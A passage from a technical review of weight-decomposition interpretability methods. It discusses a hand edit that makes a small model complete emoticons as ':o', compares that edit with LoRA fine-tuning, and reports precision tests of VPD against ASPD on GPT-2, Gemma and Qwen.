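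Goodfire calls an attribution graph "a rough approximation" of how strongly the subcomponents interact, which seems right. The graph records one run, and explaining how the network handles new inputs would require knowing the function each edge represents. An attribution graph drawn between singular directions would have the same limit, so this doesn't favour either way of splitting a matrix.

### Rewriting one part by hand

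Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Most colons have nothing to do with emoticons, so they needed a part that responds to the eyes of an emoticon but not to the same characters elsewhere. They found six such parts in the third layer's down matrix.

They chose one of these, kept its read direction v, and replaced its write direction u. Let ô be the row of the unembedding matrix for the token "o", scaled to length one. The new write direction is −αô, where α sets the strength of the edit, and the edited matrix is

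W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ.

The minus sign is there because v · x is negative on emoticon eyes. If v · x is −2 and α is 3, the original part adds −2u to the residual stream and the edited part adds 6ô. This raises the score of "o", although the fourth layer can still change the result.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same down matrix with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves W fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. They trained LoRAs on either 10 or 947 examples, each containing a token on which the chosen subcomponent was important and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded "o" after the emoticon's eyes and penalised changes to the predictions at the other positions.

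They measured side effects with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models, separately for the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon's eyes and for tokens from the whole dataset on which the subcomponent wasn't important. They varied the strength of both kinds of edit and compared the side effects with the probability of "o".

| LoRA training set | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
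|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | LoRA better | Manual edit better |
| 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The manual edit works, but fine-tuning on enough examples works better. This is expected, because the manual edit changes W by a rank-one matrix, which a LoRA of any rank could also have learned. More notably, the manual edit was chosen without optimisation, yet it caused less damage on general text than a LoRA trained on 10 examples.

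The test also somewhat favoured the manual edit. Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponent's importance to decide which tokens counted as emoticon eyes. If the subcomponent is important on a token that isn't part of an emoticon, writing "o" there still counts as a success, and emoticons it misses don't count as failures. They also call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated parts.

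Goodfire says the edit required no training and had side effects about as low as those of fine-tuning, though it acknowledges a performance gap. However, finding the part to edit required a decomposition that took more computation than training the model. That computation would be worthwhile if people could reuse the decomposition for many edits. The researchers suggest that hand edits could be useful where labelled examples are scarce, or where someone needs to understand what an edit changes. They also propose training a LoRA that can use only the read or write directions of chosen subcomponents, which could combine some advantages of hand edits and fine-tuning.

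The experiment has no simpler baseline, so it doesn't show whether the decomposition was needed. One such baseline would average the down matrix's inputs on emoticon colons, subtract the average on ordinary colons, and use the difference as the read direction for the same kind of edit. If that edit worked equally well, the experiment would provide little evidence of the value of VPD's parts.

### A less favourable test

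Cao and colleagues tested edits on many targets instead of one chosen example. For each of the three matrices on which they had compared VPD with ASPD, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and picked one of its features as a target. They used gradients to estimate which parts affected that feature most, and deleted up to 50 of them from the weights. They scored each edit by dividing the change in the target by the change in the other features, and compared this with the score for deleting the same number of random parts.

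A ratio of 1 means an edit is no more precise than a random one. For single targets, VPD's ratios were 0.9 on GPT-2 small, 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.9 on Qwen-3-8B, while ASPD's were 3.1, 2.7 and 6.7. With several targets at once, VPD's ratios were between 0.4 and 0.9.

This is a poor result for VPD, and one successful emoticon edit doesn't outweigh it. The result doesn't settle how useful VPD's parts could be, though, because VPD may have trained badly on the larger models and the test measures changes at the matrix's own output, not the network's final output.

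In the setting where researchers have studied singular directions most closely, Cao and colleagues edited one of GPT-2 small's inhibition heads. They deleted a query part and a key part that ASPD had found, which greatly weakened the head's characteristic attention pattern. They also traced the head's inputs back to a duplicate-token head and to a head that continues repeated patterns. Merullo and colleagues had used singular directions to follow signals through the same circuit, but they measured average effects on the mover head over many sentences, while Cao and colleagues show the effect of their edit in a single attention pattern. ASPD's parts also don't have to pass the removal test, so even a matched comparison would reveal little about VPD.

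Published edits to singular directions steered attention in GPT-2, flipped pronouns and removed background cues from CLIP. VPD's one edit changed emoticons in a small model trained for the purpose. The two methods can't be ranked from these results because the models and tasks differ. A direct test would apply SVD to the same down matrix, choose the singular direction that best separates emoticon eyes from other uses of the same characters, and change its write direction as the VPD edit did.
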